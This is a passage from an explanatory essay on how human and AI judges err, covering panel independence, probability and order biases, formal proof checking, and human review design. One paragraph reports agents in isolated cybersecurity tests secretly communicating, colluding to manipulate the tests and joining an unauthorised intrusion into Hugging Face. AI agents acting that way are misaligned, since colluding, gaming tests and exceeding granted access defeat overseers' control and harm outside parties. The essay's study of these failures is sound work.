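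The correlations in the last row come from the formula for effective votes. On MNLI, for example, the correlation is (10/5.79 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.08. The difference in panel size hardly matters, since nine people with that correlation would still have about 5.5 effective votes.

Kohli simulated the ten-person panel by drawing ten labels at random for each item, from about 100 that people had given it. The result describes an average panel of strangers. A committee whose members had the same training might make more similar errors.

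A more serious problem is that the answer counted as correct for each item was the one most of the same 100 people had chosen. If 80 of them misread a sentence and all nine models read it properly, the scoring would mark the people right and the models wrong. It therefore never counts an error that most people share, which makes people look more independent than they are and models less independent.

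Carelessness also raises the number of effective votes. Ten people guessing at random would count as ten effective votes but provide no useful information. The gap in the table is large enough that people's errors probably overlap less, but a fair test would need real panels and an answer key that doesn't come from the people being tested.

### Errors in judging probabilities

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 with 553 Americans from an earlier experiment. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, the participants had estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states. Some questions combined two results. Biden can't be more likely to win both Ohio and Michigan than to win Ohio, so a higher estimate for the combination is a conjunction error. A disjunction error is judging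 that at least one of two results is less likely than one of them alone.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgments with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors that put the combination above both of its parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction judgments with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The researchers tried to put GPT-5 in a similar position to the people. They gave it each person's age, gender, education and home state, asked for first impressions, and told it to answer as if the result were unknown. They showed it only its last seven questions and answers. GPT-5 may still have drawn on its knowledge of the result, but it didn't simply report the winners, because on average it favoured Trump in Georgia, which Biden won.

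These figures measure whether the estimates are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. They also come from one model, GPT-5, answering as 553 characters, and its errors were much more uniform than people's. The characters' rates of conjunction and disjunction errors correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both errors in GPT-5, in which case one remedy might correct both.

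Comparisons between AI models and people become outdated quickly. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT made the conjunction error on 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 of 20 for people. The newer model did better than people, though on different tasks.

A model can be more biased than people in one respect and less in another. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-4 called a treatment inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly, and never when the patient did well. GPT-4 almost always accounted for how common a disease was when interpreting a screening test, which people often fail to do.

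### The same procedure for people and models

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match between AI and human procedures. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases that 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, had already assessed. Each case had one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. In about half the assessments, the judge rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 only at the end. In the rest, the judge also gave an interim rating after the first block.

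The order of the blocks shouldn't affect the final rating. The table shows how many points higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

| | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Here, asking for an interim rating made the order of the evidence matter more for people and for both models, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. It makes a judge consider part of the evidence separately and leaves a record. With an interim rating, people's final ratings moved further toward whichever evidence came last, while GPT-4o's rose in both orders, from 3.5 to 4.2 in one and from 4.8 to 6.0 in the other. The same procedure can therefore have different side effects in people and in a model.

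Bessis and colleagues also tried three prompts meant to reduce bias, but only on the models. None of the prompts eliminated the effect of order, though telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced it by about a third of a point.

### Copying, blinding and rerunning a model

A designer can start a fresh copy of a model for every question. Jhang planned more than 32,000 calls, each in a new session with no memory of the others. Researchers who want several separate estimates from one person have to leave time between them, and the person may still remember the earlier answers. Fresh copies also make some safeguards easier. For example, one copy could judge a criminal case with the incriminating evidence first and another with it last, and a program could average their ratings. A single human judge can't do the same, because they would already know the evidence the second time.

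Fresh copies of an AI model don't make independent errors, though. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev had to say whether someone was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have it and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version of this well-known problem correctly all 500 times, and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. Repeating either version alone would have suggested that Jev was completely reliable. Only comparing the two showed that its success depended on the wording. Perhaps Jev had learned the answer to the original problem without learning the rule behind it.

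Rerunning a case with one detail changed can also test an individual decision. *New model, old risks* tested GPT-5 on the same clinical cases several times, changing only the patient's social group. GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in every case for several LGBTQIA+ groups, and its recommendations on urgency and testing also varied by group. A hospital could run this check on a single patient's case before acting on the advice. A doctor can't reassess a case this way, because they can't forget the patient's details once they have seen them. If changing the group changes the answer, someone still has to decide which answer is right, or whether the group was medically relevant.

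Copies can be hard to keep separate when they work as agents with access to tools. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were taking OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised efforts to manipulate the tests, and about 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An ordinary question to a model without tools doesn't carry this risk, but a designer who relies on agents' independence needs to check that they are separate.

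A program can record everything a model reads and writes, whereas jurors deliberate in private and reviewers rarely write down everything they considered. The record may still omit the cause of a decision. In the discussions between agents that Batra and colleagues studied, many agents had already settled on a new answer before writing any of the reasoning that appeared to lead to it. Logs are therefore better evidence of what information a model had than of why it decided as it did.

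### Reputation, liability and appeal

Human institutions can hold people responsible over time. A reviewer may care about their reputation, a surgeon can be sued, and someone who loses a case can often appeal. Törnberg points out that operators can copy or replace an AI agent, or give it a new identity, which weakens the effect of reputation. The proposed remedy is to hold the person or organisation that operates the agent accountable and to record which model produced each piece of work.

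Törnberg's argument is theoretical, and the evidence that reputation improves human judgment is mixed. Famous authors' names swayed reviewers in Tomkins and colleagues' experiment, so reputation can bias judgment as well as encourage care. Public accountability does not guarantee better outcomes either. Ontario's hospitals had to report their use of surgical checklists, and deaths did not clearly fall.

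An appeal helps only if the second judge can correct the first. Two human committees often disagree, so an appeal may succeed by luck. But when a model's decision is appealed to a fresh copy of the model, a copy with the same bias will probably uphold the mistake. An appeal against an AI decision therefore needs a judge, such as a person or a suitable program, whose errors differ from the model's.

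### Errors in published proofs

A machine procedure recently found errors that generations of human experts had missed or left uncorrected. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean over 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code.

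In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found mostly minor problems in the published work, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions in theorems. But they also had to make 34 noteworthy departures from it. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route.

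Mathematicians were therefore right about the conclusion even though one of the arguments for it failed. An expert reading a long proof may accept a gap because the next result is familiar or the gap looks easy to fill. Lean's kernel rejects a proof with such a gap. This kind of check finds conclusions that don't follow from their premises, including those that need a condition the author left out. It would not find a biased method of assigning patients in a medical trial, because that fault is in how researchers gathered the evidence.

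The kernel also doesn't check the original papers. AI agents translate them into Lean, and an agent that finds a faulty step can replace it with a valid one. Lean will accept the new proof, so people learn about the old error only if someone records the change. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a successful translation therefore doesn't show that the written proof was right. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the Lean proof, but the written proof needs to be checked separately.

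Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of every text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. But people can still check a particular translation.

Xena calls the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's formal statement is right. For instance, nobody could have proved the statement if a definition had left out one of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification. But a definition that let in extra groups might have gone unnoticed.

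### Törnberg's principles for AI institutions

Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions in which AI agents work together, using scientific research as the main example. Three of them deal directly with error:

- **Independence.** Journals should choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. They should record each assessment before reviewers see one another's, and keep track of which model wrote it so that people can look for shared errors.
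- **Criticism and correction.** Publication should be provisional. Journals should reward agents for repeating studies and challenging results, and should link each correction to later work that relied on the disputed finding.
- **Contestable authority.** Editors should earn their power through a record of good decisions. They should give reasons, and an independent appeal should be able to overturn them.

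The other four cover sharing review work, separating tasks that call for different kinds of judgment, keeping people in charge of goals and risks, and revising rules when they have unexpected effects.

The evidence supports some of these proposals better than others. Recording separate assessments before discussion preserves information that discussion can destroy, in groups of people and of models. Choosing models from different families is less dependable, since Gorbett and colleagues found that it did little to reduce false agreement. Törnberg acknowledges that rewarding editors for past decisions could encourage them to agree with the majority.

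Törnberg warns against simply copying human rules, because they often depend on conditions that AI agents change. Peer review, for example, has relied on researchers' sense of obligation to review one another's work and on the effort it takes to write a paper. Agents have no such obligation and can produce papers much faster than people can check them. Törnberg suggests a system in which operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them when they submit papers. But this could lead agents to write superficial reviews or trade favours, so journals might need to review the reviews.

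Törnberg proposes testing which rules work by giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Agents in one population might assess papers independently, while those in another discuss them first. Researchers could plant errors in the papers and count how many each population finds. They could then vary several rules at once to see whether a rule that helps alone still helps when combined with others.

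Testing the effect of a single rule is much harder in human institutions than with AI agents. When hospitals introduced surgical checklists, for instance, other aspects of care may have changed too. With agents, researchers can change one rule and repeat the test many times. However, the results might apply only to the models tested, because copies of one model behave in much the same way. Researchers would need to repeat each experiment with other models before adopting a rule widely.

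They would also have to measure more than accuracy, because a population might find more errors while ignoring limits that people had set. Törnberg therefore recommends scoring error-finding and respect for those limits separately. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that uses five of the seven principles, and declares this a competing interest. The paper presents MoltJournal as an illustration and gives no results showing that its rules work.

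### Review tiers in one AI system

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes Cognitive Core, a system that includes human review in the decision process. It divides a decision into steps such as gathering evidence, checking it against rules and challenging the conclusion. It then assigns the case to one of four tiers. Cases in "auto" and "spot check" can go ahead, while those in "gate" and "hold" stop and wait. In many other systems, a person can override a decision but doesn't have to approve it first.

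Each entry in the system's log contains a digital fingerprint that depends on the entries before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match, so the tampering can be detected. This protects the record but doesn't correct wrong judgments.

Seck tested the system on only 11 cases, all appeals against an insurer's refusal to approve medical treatment, and compared it with two standard ways of prompting a model.

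| | Correct | Errors with no signal for human review |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 10 of 11 | 0 |
| ReAct | 6 of 11 | 5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 11 | 6 |

Differences of four or five cases could be due to chance. Seck also describes two cases that Cognitive Core got wrong, but a score of 10 out of 11 allows only one error. The last column depends partly on how the systems are designed. Every error by the two comparison systems went through without a signal, which suggests they had no way to refer a case to a person. A system that referred every case would have no such errors either, so a larger test should also compare how much work each system creates for reviewers.

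In the test, the comparison systems tended to overturn the insurer's refusal whether or not the patient met the criteria. A review tier might help with this bias, but running the systems again would probably not have corrected it.

### The case for human reviewers, and its limits

People must still decide what a check should establish. Lean, for instance, can't tell whether a formal statement is the intended one. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven mathematicians, supports using AI to formalise mathematics on a large scale. But it expresses deep concern about calls to do so as quickly as possible, which it says would probably cause lasting damage. An experiment can test whether agents keep to the goals people have set, but Törnberg notes that it can't establish whether those goals are legitimate.

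Human reviewers may also catch errors that models share, even if people are less independent than Kohli's figures imply. An institution can question a named official about a decision and hold that person responsible for it.

The main objection to relying on human review is that reviewers are scarce and have biases of their own. In the legal cases, the order of evidence affected people more than it affected GPT-5.2, and reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study found only about three of the nine major errors in each paper. If AI systems produce far more work, reviewers will have less time for each item and may miss more. Requiring a person to approve everything could then create a long queue without improving decisions much.

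Institutions can make better use of a limited number of reviewers by sending them the most doubtful cases. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and people can review 1,000. A random selection would include about 50 of the errors. If the system instead referred 1,000 doubtful cases and 30% of them were wrong, reviewers would see 300 of the errors.

But the system won't refer a case if it is confidently wrong, so some random checks are still worthwhile. If reviewers checked 800 referred cases and 200 random ones, they would see about 240 errors in the referred cases and six in the random ones. The random checks find few errors, but they show that nearly 3% of the decisions the system didn't refer are wrong. If those six errors are all in the same direction, they may also reveal a bias that the system's own checks share.
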